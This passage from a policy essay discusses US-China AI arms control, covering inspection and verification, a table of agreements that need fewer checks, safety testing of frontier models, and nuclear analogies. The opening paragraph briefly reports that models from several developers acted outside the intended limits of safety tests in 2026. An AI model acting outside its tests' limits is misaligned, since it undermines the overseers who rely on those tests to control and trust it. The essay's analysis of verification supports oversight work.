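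An accident could make the two countries more willing to accept limits on AI. The German Marshall Fund points out that in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot all acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. For several years after the atomic bomb, proposals that would normally have seemed extreme received serious consideration, but most of them failed. An AI accident may likewise lead to negotiations without producing an agreement.

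China has its own reasons to resist inspection. It has declined to join American and Russian talks on nuclear limits, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Secrecy also protects a weaker country, because a rival that knows exactly what weapons the country has may find it easier to attack. The same reasoning applies to a country with fewer AI chips. But China does accept international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Verification could also benefit China, because the United States would have less need for broad export bans if it could confirm how buyers use exported chips.

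### Agreements that need fewer checks

An agreement can hold without inspections if a country would gain little by secretly breaking it, or if the violation would soon become obvious. The agreements below differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | How the other side might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before very large training runs | Small | Satellite images or an unexpectedly strong model |
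| No open release of models that fail agreed weapons tests | Small | Anyone can download the model and test it |
| No AI cyberattacks on power grids | Possibly large in a war | The damage, though the attacker may be hard to identify |
| Safety tests for every frontier model | Perhaps a few months | Checks on declared models, leaks about hidden ones |
| A halt before superintelligence | Possibly decisive | Only a full system of checks would do |

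The rule on open models looks especially practical because compliance would be public and neither country would have to admit an inspector. But the rule would cover only models that developers publish, and the two governments would first have to agree on the tests.

The United States and China could require safety tests on other models even if they couldn't verify full compliance. Proving that a particular model passed a test is much easier than proving that no secret model exists anywhere in the country. A developer could prove that a model passed by running the test on a guarded computer, while satellites and whistleblowers would give some protection against secret models. Some cheating might go undetected, but every honestly declared model would be safer than without the rule.

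The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons relies on self-interest instead, since neither president wants a machine to start a nuclear war. That could change if a government came to fear that an attack would destroy its leadership before anyone could respond. Soviet leaders built "dead hand" because of such a fear, and an unverified promise would be least reliable when a government had that fear.
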